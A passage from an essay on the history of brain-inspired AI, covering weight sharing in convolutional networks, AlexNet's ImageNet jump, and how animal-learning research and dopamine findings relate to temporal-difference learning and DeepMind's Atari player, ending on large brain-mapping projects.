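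If each of the nine sums had its own weight for each of the 16 pixels, the layer would need 144 weights. Limiting each sum to a patch of four pixels reduces that to 36, and weight sharing, which uses the same filter for every patch, reduces it to 4. In the neocognitron, the first S-layer has 16 × 16 × 24 cells with 25 inputs each, or 153,600 connections, but only 24 × 25 = 600 different weights. For all three S-layers together, sharing reduces about 1.13 million adjustable excitatory connections to 29,400 weights.

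A network with fewer weights needs fewer training examples because it has less capacity to memorise them. Sharing weights also lets every part of every picture train the same filter, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere in the picture.

### Reading zip codes

Fukushima had the architecture but not a good way to train it. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), by Yann LeCun, Bernhard Boser and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, combined shared filters with backpropagation. In tests on handwritten digits from American zip codes, the network set aside about 9% as too uncertain, which a postal clerk could read instead, and got 1% of the rest wrong.

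Physiology had suggested the design, but LeCun and colleagues justified it on statistical grounds. They wanted to minimise the number of weights the network had to learn without weakening it too much, because this makes it more likely to handle new examples correctly. According to AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing*, a patent application from the same group describes a network with about 90,000 connections but only about 2,600 free parameters. In a companion paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), the group described such restrictions as constraints drawn from the task.

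In *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy considers the companion paper the earliest real-world application of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. The network had only about 1,000 units and the dataset only 7,291 small images. When Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022, training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days on a workstation for the original. Using training techniques invented since 1989, he removed about 60% of the errors without adding any data, so the design had been much better than its first results suggested.

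In 1998 LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner reported that a commercial system built around convolutional networks was reading several million bank cheques a day.

### What the recordings did not show

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the Harvard neuroscientist Samuel Gershman (2024) accepts that the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks. But he argues that weight sharing, the assumption that made them work, contradicted the biological data from the start. It requires the cells in a plane to be shifted copies of one another, and the cells recorded in 1959 differed in many ways.

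Some receptive fields had a narrow centre with broad flanks, and others a broad centre with narrow flanks. In many, the two flanks differed in size and shape, and a few fields seemed to have only two regions side by side. Their widths ranged from 4 to 10 degrees, a large spread considering that the zone of sharpest vision covers about one degree. The cells also differed in their resting activity, their response to movement and which eye drove them. Of the 45 cells, 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either. The neocognitron and nearly all its descendants left out all this variety. A shared filter also has the same size everywhere, but Gershman adds that a 1974 study by the same physiologists, which Fukushima did not cite, found that receptive fields grow with distance from the centre of gaze.

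Gershman concludes that the biologically implausible part had the greatest practical value because it drastically reduced the number of weights to learn. He allows that the complexity engineers left out might still be useful, since models based on the classic description of simple and complex cells explain surprisingly little of the activity recorded in the visual cortex. But he doubts that just looking at more recordings will reveal what is missing.

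The variety among the cells is weaker evidence against sharing than it first appears. A convolutional layer has many filters, 24 in each layer of the neocognitron, so two cells with differently shaped fields could belong to different planes. A physiologist could refute sharing only by showing that a kind of cell found in one part of the visual field is missing from another, and a sample of 45 cells is too small for that. Hubel and Wiesel even described something like repetition in their 1962 paper, with each small region of the visual field represented for one orientation after another.

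The change in field size is a real contradiction, though, and Fukushima could have learned of it without the 1974 study, because the 1962 paper, which he did cite, already mentions that receptive fields are smaller near the centre of gaze. He called the identical inputs within a plane a hypothesis and wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses develop in that way. His only support was indirect. When surgeons remove half of the brain area that receives a fish's visual signals, the whole retina re-forms an orderly map on the half that remains.

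Local receptive fields, the alternation between detecting a feature and tolerating its movement, and the stacking of such layers all came from the cortex. Exact weight sharing, which uses the same weights at every position, was Fukushima's simplification. To test how much it matters, Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) trained networks in which each position had its own weights. These performed as well as ordinary convolutional networks if the training pictures included enough shifted versions. The filters at different positions also became similar through training alone, a similarity that networks with weight sharing don't have to learn from data.

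### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Despite the digit reader, most vision researchers continued to design features by hand and train only a simple classifier on top, and this method won the first ImageNet contest in 2010. The contest had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, while its best-known predecessor had fewer than 20,000 in 20 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

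*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists every team's results. In 2010 the winner had an error of 28.2%, while Hminmax, an entry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 54.4%. Judging by its name and makers, Hminmax was a version of HMAX, a model of the visual cortex with alternating layers of simple and complex cells. Its result shows that this cortical layout was not enough by itself for competitive accuracy.

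In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. It had eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional, and 60 million parameters. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

Many accounts give the winning error as 15.3% rather than 16.4%, and both figures are correct. The Toronto team got 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's data. A single network had an error of 18.2%. Adding two networks first trained on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, which had about 15 million pictures, lowered the error to 15.3%. The paper's abstract compares 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, but the runner-up had not used extra data, so 16.4% is the right figure for a fair comparison.

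### What each ingredient added

Convolution had been available for more than twenty years, so it cannot explain why the advance came in 2012. But AlexNet could hardly have existed without it. The network's first layer had 290,400 units, each connected to a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Because these units shared 96 filters, the layer needed only about 35,000 weights. If each unit had had its own weights, the layer would have needed about 105 million, more than the entire network had.

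Graphics processors, chips designed to draw the images in video games, made the training practical. They carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits a network that applies the same filter to every part of an image. The Toronto team trained the network for five to six days on two graphics cards, using an unusually efficient program that Krizhevsky wrote. The team said the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to wait.

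ImageNet's creators obtained the labelled data by paying large numbers of people over the internet to check pictures. By 2014 the full collection had more than 14 million pictures. A network with 60 million parameters would have memorised a dataset as small as the 7,291 digits used in 1989. But adding more pictures brought diminishing returns. The extra pictures used to reach the 15.3% error rate outnumbered the contest's own set by more than ten to one, yet lowered the error by only about one percentage point, though only two of the seven networks were trained on them.

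AlexNet used the rectifier as its activation function, which determines what a unit passes on. The rectifier replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most earlier networks used an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, where error signals almost vanish. In a test on small images, Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that a network with rectifiers reached a given training error about six times faster than one with an S-shaped curve. Fukushima's S-cells had used the same function in 1980. Their outputs represented firing rates, which cannot be negative, so the rectifier also has a partly biological history.

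Dropout randomly switches off half the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular other units. The Toronto team found that the network memorised its training pictures to a substantial degree without dropout, but they did not publish a figure for its effect on the contest score. Hinton and his colleagues compared dropout to sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up combinations of genes, but this analogy is not a finding about the brain.

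One component did come directly from neuroscience. The team let strongly active units suppress others at the same position, imitating the lateral inhibition found among real neurons. Removing this raised the error by 1.2 percentage points. But two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford found that it did not help their deeper network, and they left it out.

The ingredients depended on one another, so nobody can divide the ten-point lead among them. More data would have been little use without the processors, and a network of that size would have needed many more pictures without dropout. Russakovsky and colleagues were able to separate the effects of data and methods more cleanly for a related task, finding every object in a picture. When an Amsterdam team's 2013 program was trained on the larger 2014 dataset, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3 points. The team's improved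 program scored 32.0 on the larger dataset, so a year of better methods raised the score more than the extra data did.

### Three, four or six years

AI Impacts measured AlexNet against the two earlier contests. The best error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the old pace was 2.4 points a year. In 2012 the error fell by another 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at that pace. Subtracting the one year that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of about three years. The other two scales give somewhat more:

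| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Ratio | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of the error | 0.128 halvings | 0.654 halvings | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| Reciprocal (pictures per mistake) | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |

Using 15.3% instead of 16.4% would raise the results to about 3, 5 and 7 years, all below the ten years that count as a moderate discontinuity.

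AI Impacts acknowledges that a trend based on two points is very weak evidence. This one is even weaker because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the 2010 and 2011 contests, partly to remove ones such as "New Zealand beach" whose objects were hard to locate. If the new test was one percentage point easier, the real gain in 2011 was only 1.4 points, and the discontinuity grows from 2.9 to 5.7 years. If it was one point harder, the discontinuity shrinks to 1.8 years.

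The older methods may also have been slowing down. The best of them had an error of 26.2% in 2012, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. They had improved by one percentage point a year since 2010, and at that rate AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points was equal to almost ten years of progress. The official estimate of three to six years is reasonable given the method, but too uncertain to rely on heavily.

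After 2012, the winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. From 2012 to 2015 the error halved about every 16 months, or 0.73 times a year, nearly six times the pace before AlexNet. By that measure, progress in 2014 and in 2015 was even faster than in 2012. AlexNet therefore looks more like the first year of a steeper trend than a single leap, much as with superconductors after 1986.

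Part of the reason was that most teams switched to convolutional networks. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, compared with 21 in the first three years combined, and the great majority used these networks. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), Rick Korzekwa estimates that image classifiers took more than 14 years to match an untrained person. They reached that level with AlexNet and passed a trained person three years later. The human figures are rough, because the untrained standard was the median error of five members and friends of AI Impacts, 19%, and the trained standard of 5.1% came from one person who labelled 1,500 pictures.

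Neuroscience contributed little to this faster progress, which came mainly from deeper networks and better ways to train them. "Going Deeper with Convolutions", which introduced the 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, credits part of the network's layout to intuitions from Hebb's principle, but the connection is loose.

There was also some warning of the 2012 result. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used graphics processors to train convolutional networks that recognised German traffic signs more accurately than people did. Someone who followed that work could have expected the method to do well on larger problems, although most of the field evidently did not.

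### Vision without the cortical layout

The first useful machine, the digit reader, came 30 years after the recordings of 1959 and 27 years after the wiring scheme of 1962. AlexNet came 53 years after the recordings and 50 years after the wiring scheme. Most of the delay was a wait, first for a training method and then for data and faster chips.

Engineers had their own routes to parts of the design, so it is unclear how much the cat experiments sped up its arrival. They had long applied the same filter across a whole image in signal processing. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams tied weights together in a small network so that it could tell a T from a C in any position. By the end of the decade, Alex Waibel and colleagues were sharing weights across moments in time to recognise speech. These researchers may have known of the neocognitron, so their work is not clear evidence of independent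 invention. But anyone who wants a machine to recognise an object wherever it appears will sooner or later try the same detector everywhere.

The vision transformer, a later architecture, offers a more direct test. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced it in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), adapting the Transformer from language to vision. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and lets every patch draw on information from every other from the first layer on. It has no small receptive fields that widen from layer to layer and no pooling between stages. Apart from what the division into patches provides, it has to learn from examples which parts of a picture are close together.

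When the Google team trained these networks on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the networks scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million pictures, the order reversed, because the convolutional layout had been making up for a lack of training data. The best transformer named the right category with its first guess 88.55% of the time, slightly better than the best convolutional networks, and took less computation to train. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook soon narrowed the gap using ImageNet alone, reaching 83.1% with a transformer trained on many altered copies of each picture.

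Convolutional networks are still useful. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained them on about four billion pictures and reached 90.4% accuracy, similar to transformers trained with comparable computation. Meta's largest DINOv3 vision model, released in 2025, is a transformer with seven billion parameters, but Meta also released smaller convolutional versions. With enough data and computation, the choice between the two now seems to matter little for accuracy.

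Vision transformers do keep one feature of the earlier design, however, because they apply the same weights to every patch. Gershman considers this weight sharing the feature least faithful to biology. The hierarchy of growing receptive fields, which Hubel and Wiesel did propose, proved dispensable.

In 2012 the largest public collection of labelled pictures was much too small for the approach Google took in 2020, so the cortical layout helped a great deal at the time. If nobody had thought of convolution, machines might not have recognised photographs well until 2020, or even later, because AlexNet's victory persuaded many researchers and companies to invest in neural networks. But engineers were already converging on shared filters in the 1980s for their own reasons, so the physiology, published half a century before AlexNet won, probably brought convolutional networks forward by a few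 years.

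## Animal learning, dopamine and game-playing machines, 1972 to 2020

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had already labelled, but animals rarely get that kind of help. A rat in a maze either finds food or doesn't, and nobody tells it which of its last twenty turns was the mistake. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with this problem, a program tries actions, receives rewards and has to work out which actions earned them. The field owes more to psychologists who watched animals behave than to physiologists who recorded from neurons, although histories of brain-inspired AI often credit both groups' work to "neuroscience".

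### Learning from surprise

Ivan Pavlov's dogs repeatedly heard a sound shortly before food arrived, until they salivated at the sound alone. For decades most psychologists assumed that such pairing was enough for learning, as it is in Hebb's rule. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin found a case where it wasn't. He taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, and then added a light to the noise. The light preceded every shock from then on, but the rats showed little fear of it on its own. They already expected the shock because of the noise, so the light gave them nothing new to learn.

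In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains this effect, which psychologists call blocking. A software guide on CRAN, an archive of statistical programs, gives a version of it that amounts to this:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the strength of the association between cue i and the outcome, such as food. The number αᵢ depends on the cue, β depends on the outcome, and together they set the speed of learning. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present. The animal learns only from the difference between what happened and what it expected.

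Suppose a bell predicts food, with λ = 1 and αβ = 0.5. The bell's strength starts at 0 and rises to 0.5 on the first trial, 0.75 on the second and 0.875 on the third. After ten trials it is 0.999. If the experimenter then adds a light, the error is only 0.001, so the light gains almost no strength, as Kamin found. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, found the rule used in research on social psychology, verbal learning and even colour after-images, and concluded that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential.

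However, engineers already had the formula. Widrow and Hoff had used it to train ADALINE in 1960, twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner reached it from experiments on animals. The two rules are the same if a cue counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Sutton and Barto pointed out the match in 1981.

### Predicting the next prediction

The 1972 Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot represent when things happen within the trial. It also fails to predict second-order conditioning. If a dog has learned that a bell predicts food, and a light then comes before the bell, the dog will start to respond to the light even though food never directly followed it. Under the rule, the light gains no associative strength on trials without food.

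Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who worked together at the University of Massachusetts, extended the rule to deal with time. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2022) put the two versions side by side:

Rescorla-Wagner: V(cue) ← V(cue) + η[R − V(cue)]

Temporal difference: V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + η[r(Sₜ₊₁) + V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Here Sₜ is the situation at time t, V is the total future reward the learner expects from it, r is any reward that arrives at the next step, and η is the speed of learning. The second rule compares the prediction at one moment with the reward and prediction one step later, so the learner can update before the final outcome is known. The number in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. Similarly, a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain for Wednesday on Monday, then raises it to 80% on Tuesday, can already tell that Monday's forecast was probably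 too low.

In this example, each trial consists of a bell, a pause and then food worth 1, with η = 0.5 and both values starting at zero. The bell rings at unpredictable times, so the expectation just before it rings stays at zero, and the error when it rings equals the bell's current value.

| Trial | Error when the bell rings | Error as the pause begins | Error when food arrives | New value of bell | New value of pause |
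|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

On the first trial, only the food is surprising. By the tenth, the surprise comes at the bell, and the food causes almost no error. If the experimenter then withholds the food, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A light that came before the bell would acquire value from the bell, just as the bell acquired it from the pause, so the rule also handles second-order conditioning. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) presented the rule as an account of how animals learn.

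### From backgammon to dopamine

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used temporal-difference learning to train TD-Gammon, a network that played backgammon. The network took in a board position and estimated the chance of winning. After each move, the program compared the new estimate with the previous one and used the difference to adjust the network's weights through backpropagation. TD-Gammon learned by playing both sides, so it needed no human games.

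The first version was given little more than the rules and, after 300,000 games against itself, played about as well as the best existing programs. A later version lost 13 points in 51 games against leading human players. After 1.5 million practice games and the addition of a short look-ahead search, the program lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices. About twenty years therefore passed between the Rescorla-Wagner rule and a machine that did something new. In 1983, Sutton, Barto and Charles Anderson had trained a program to balance a pole on a cart, but a learning machine had already done that in the 1960s.

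The connection with dopamine came afterward. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues in Switzerland had been recording from neurons in monkeys' midbrains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound predicted the juice, the cells fired in a burst at the cue, and the juice itself had little effect. If the juice failed to arrive, the cells fell briefly silent when it was due. These responses match the three patterns in the bell example: an error at the reward, an error at the cue, and a negative error when the reward is missing.

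Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out the match in *Science* in 1997. *Using Aperiodic Reinforcement for Directed Self-Organization During Development*, an early 1990s paper that Dayan and Montague co-wrote, had already put the temporal-difference error into a model of how the brain wires itself. Also in 1997, Dayan and Long reported that the model had correctly predicted new experimental findings, but that it shared a weakness with the Rescorla-Wagner rule because it simply adds up the predictions from different cues.

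Dopamine research therefore played no part in the invention of temporal-difference learning or in TD-Gammon. Physiologists could interpret the dopamine recordings because machine-learning researchers had already written down the equation that fit them.

### Did the animals supply the idea?

The dopamine findings came after the algorithm, but older experiments on behaviour may have led to it. Gershman thinks their influence was weak. He compares two works by Sutton and Barto on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990, which relied on largely the same animal experiments. Only the later one used the full temporal-difference algorithm. If the experiments had strongly inspired the algorithm, he argues, the two men should have found it in 1981. Their understanding of the engineering problem changed between the two works, and Sutton set out a general method of prediction in 1988. Once they had solved the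 engineering problem, the animal data made more sense.

In 1978 Sutton described learning rules driven by changes in successive predictions, and the 1981 model used one. Dayan and Long cite the 1981 paper as a source of the temporal-difference error, though its model did not cleanly separate the reward received from the reward still to come. Gershman is right that engineering supplied that separation, but earlier papers about animals already contained most of the idea.

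Psychology also defined the problem. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that animals tend to repeat responses that lead to satisfaction and abandon those that lead to discomfort. By the 1970s most AI researchers had drifted into training programs on correct answers, often without noticing that this was a different task from learning through consequences. Harry Klopf, drawing heavily on animal psychology, objected that they had left out the drive to get something from the environment. His argument led Sutton and Barto to work on reinforcement learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes psychologists and applied mathematicians as working on reinforcement learning in parallel. The mathematicians' main contribution was dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method from the 1950s for choosing the best sequence of actions when the rules of the situation are known. Chris Watkins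 combined dynamic programming with temporal-difference learning in 1989.

There is good evidence that temporal-difference learning was invented independently. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 adjusted its evaluation of a position using its evaluations of later positions. He mentioned no animal research, and he probably took the idea from Claude Shannon's proposals for computer chess. Ian Witten published what seems to be the first explicit temporal-difference rule in 1977, for a controller that adapted to its surroundings. Sutton and Barto came across his paper only in 1981, when they were finishing their own work.

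So somebody would have found the rule without Rescorla and Wagner. But only Sutton and Barto's version started a field, not Samuel's or Witten's. Reinforcement learning probably developed some years earlier because of psychology, mainly because it persuaded a few people that learning from rewards deserved its own theory.

### Replay in machines and in rats

Attempts to use TD-Gammon's approach for chess, Go and draughts were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. They also found that combining reinforcement learning with neural networks could make the weights grow without limit. Most of the field went back to simpler linear methods.

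One of the remedies was experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin of Carnegie Mellon University had already named in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991). Popular accounts often describe it as copied from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is essential for forming new memories. Lin's programs ran in a small simulated world with food, obstacles and moving enemies. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992), he explained that ordinary programs used each experience once and threw it away, which was wasteful when experiences were rare or painful to obtain. His version stored each experience as a situation, an action, the next situation and the reward, and presented it to the learning rule repeatedly.

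Lin used replay to make learning more efficient, and he cited no work on the hippocampus. He found that replay sped up learning considerably and worked better than having the program learn a model of its world and plan with it. He also warned that replaying old experiences could do harm if the rules of the environment changed.

Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published the best-known recordings, from three rats, in *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (1994), three years after Lin's paper. Certain hippocampal neurons, called place cells, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept afterward, more than they had in the sleep before. Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson had reported in 1989 that cells active during behaviour were also more active in later sleep, so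 Lin could have known of a similar finding, but nothing in his paper suggests that he did.

Lin replayed each sequence backward, from the outcome to the start, because credit for a reward then travels through the whole sequence in one pass. David Foster and Matthew Wilson later found, in 2006, that awake rats resting after a run along a track also replay the places they visited in reverse order.

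### Learning Atari games from the screen

In 2013 the London company DeepMind combined these lines of work. Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, had a doctorate in neuroscience, and the company later tried several other designs inspired by the brain. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program called a deep Q-network, or DQN, that learned to play seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score.

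Watkins's version of temporal-difference learning estimates Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward a player can expect after taking a certain action in a certain situation. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left and scores 1 point, and the network's estimate for the best next action is 1.5. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. The error is 0.35, and backpropagation adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

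The input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale. Two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters fed a layer of 256 units, and the network had one output for each possible joystick action. It had about 680,000 weights, roughly a ninetieth as many as AlexNet. At first the program acted entirely at random. After a million frames it acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the highest Q-value. It acted on every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where the blinking lasers were invisible at that interval.

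Replay kept the training stable. The program stored the last million frames of play and learned from random batches of 32. Successive frames of a game are nearly alike, and a program that learns from them in order can get stuck in a loop. If it currently favors moving left, for example, its new training data comes only from the left. Random samples from a long history break up these runs of similar data.

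Mnih and colleagues compared average scores with random play, with the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods and with an expert human player who had practised each game for about two hours:

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
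| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier learning programs on all seven games, even though they had help with the images, such as a separate channel for each colour. A program that evolved its strategies did better at Space Invaders, which is why the figure in the paper's abstract is six games. DQN beat the human player at three. It did badly at games that require long-term planning, such as Seaquest.

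In February 2015 DeepMind published a larger test in *Nature*. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that an improved DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached over 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. It needed about 38 days' worth of play per game, while the human testers again had about two hours.

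### How much did replay add?

The 2013 paper credits replay to Lin and does not mention the hippocampus. Two years later Kumaran and Hassabis, both trained in neuroscience, called replay a "neurobiologically inspired mechanism". Perhaps knowing about the hippocampus made DeepMind more confident in the technique. But the company did not need research on rats to find it, because Martin Riedmiller, who helped write the 2013 paper, had published a method in 2005 that trained a network repeatedly on a stored set of experiences.

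Kumaran and Hassabis also reported that removing replay caused "a severe deterioration in performance". The ablation in the *Nature* paper covered five games. Its authors also removed the target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for thousands of updates so that the targets don't shift at every step. In a further test they replaced the deep network with a single linear layer:

| Game | Full system | Without replay | Without target network | Linear layer only |
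|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 | 240.7 | 3.0 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 | 831.4 | 62.0 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 | 4,102.8 | 2,346.9 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 | 822.6 | 656.9 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 | 826.3 | 301.3 |

Removing replay lowered the score by between 61% and 97%. In Seaquest, removing the target network, which has no biological ancestor, lowered it even more. Replacing the deep network lowered the score most in every game. Replay was essential to this machine, but other designs worked without it. In 2016 Mnih and another group of colleagues trained many copies of a player at once, each in a different part of the game. This broke up runs of similar frames, as replay had done, and the system beat the previous best Atari results in half the training time.

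### The size of the Atari jump

AI Impacts has no figure for Atari, but the 2013 scores allow a crude estimate. Kumaran and Hassabis set random play at 0% and the human player at 100%, so that scores from different games can be compared. On that scale, the 2013 DQN scored 560% at Breakout and 6% at Seaquest, with a median of 53% across the seven games. The two earlier learners had medians of 8% and 16%.

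Those two methods came out at about the same time, and the better one extended the other, so they don't form a trend. If the step between them counts as one year of progress, the old pace was 8 points a year, and the rise from 16% to 53% would have taken about four and a half years. It took about a year and a half, so the discontinuity is about three years. On a logarithmic scale it almost disappears, because the median doubled in the first step and then slightly more than tripled. If the first step counts as two years of progress, the discontinuity on the linear scale is still under eight years. All of these figures are below the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity, but they are little better than guesses because the benchmark was so new.

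Researchers had some warning. By 2010 Riedmiller and Sascha Lange had trained a program to carry out simple control tasks from camera images, and AlexNet had just shown what convolutional networks could do. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls learning a strategy directly from pixels a major achievement, but also notes that a few games remained difficult for a long time. The 2015 system scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. By 2020 DeepMind had a program that beat the human standard in all 57 games of a larger set, using a controller that adjusted how the program learned in each game.

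DQN can be traced to the study of brains and animals more clearly than any earlier machine in this history. Its filters derive from research on the visual cortex, and its learning rule derives partly from research on conditioning. But those ideas were decades old by 2013, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule was 41 years old. DQN was new in combining them in a network large enough to learn from the screen. The same kind of reward learning now helps to train language models.

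Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a newly discovered computation in the brain would be an excellent candidate for use in machines if it proved critical to some mental ability. In reinforcement learning, the clearest recent discovery began with an idea from machines that was later found in the brain.

### A prediction about dopamine

An ordinary temporal-difference learner stores one number for each situation, the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind trained an Atari player to predict the probability of each possible future reward instead, a method called distributional reinforcement learning. Its median score over 57 games was 178% of the human standard, compared with 79% for DQN, although another set of improvements had already reached 172%.

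A group of simple learners can represent such a range if they differ in how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal odds. A learner that reacts equally to both kinds of surprise settles on a prediction of 5, the average. An optimistic learner, which reacts four times as strongly to good surprises, settles on 8, where the upward pull, 4 × (10 − 8), equals the downward pull, 1 × (8 − 0). A pessimistic learner with the opposite bias settles on 2. A reward of 4 would then be above the pessimistic learner's prediction (+2) and below the other two predictions (−1 and −4).

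If the brain learned in this way, some dopamine cells should signal that a reward was better than expected while others signal that the same reward was worse. In 2020, three years after the machine work, Dabney and colleagues tested this on recordings from mice in Naoshige Uchida's Harvard laboratory. The mice received drops of liquid in seven sizes, chosen at random. Some cells increased their firing at drops that made others fire less, and cells that reacted more strongly to better-than-expected rewards tended to need a larger drop before their firing increased. From the cells' activity, the researchers could reconstruct the approximate range of drop sizes. Physiologists had seen differences among dopamine cells before, but under the standard theory they had no reason to look for this pattern.

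Neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine signals a temporal-difference error. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals instead work backward from a reward to find its likely cause, and that dopamine marks events worth explaining. Lechen Qian, Uchida and colleagues replied in 2025 that a temporal-difference model fits the disputed kind of data if it represents the task properly. Namboodiri's group has found that mice need proportionally fewer pairings of cue and reward to learn when the rewards are further apart in time. The rule in the bell example, with a fixed η, has no such effect because only the number of trials matters.

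In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues raised another challenge to the reward-prediction theory. In one region near the back of the mouse brain's reward system, they found that dopamine tracked how unexpected an action was in a given situation, whether or not the action was rewarding. Such a signal would strengthen habits through repetition alone, a process the theory does not cover.

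## Mapping and simulating whole brains, 2005 to 2026

The cat experiments that inspired convolutional networks were small, and Hubel and Wiesel were not funded to improve computers. From 2005 onward, governments funded much larger brain projects, several of which promised better machines.

| Programme | Years | Budget | Promise about machines | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain (Switzerland) | 2005–2024 | About 20 million Swiss francs a year at its height | Secondary to understanding the brain | Simulation of a small piece of rat cortex |
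| SyNAPSE (DARPA, the US military's research agency) | From 2008 | About $100 million | Chips with the scale and low power use of a mammal's brain | The TrueNorth chip |
| Human Brain Project (European Union) | 2013–2023 | About €600 million | Computers and robots modelled on the brain | Brain atlases, shared software, two experimental computers |
| MICrONS (IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency) | From 2016 | About $100 million | Better machine learning from the algorithms of the cortex | Map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex |

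None of the four has given AI a method in wide use.

Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain in Lausanne, said in 2009 that scientists could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They had no wiring map of the tissue, so they placed the connections using rules derived from samples. The simulation produced waves of activity like those in living brain slices, but it did not perform any practical task.

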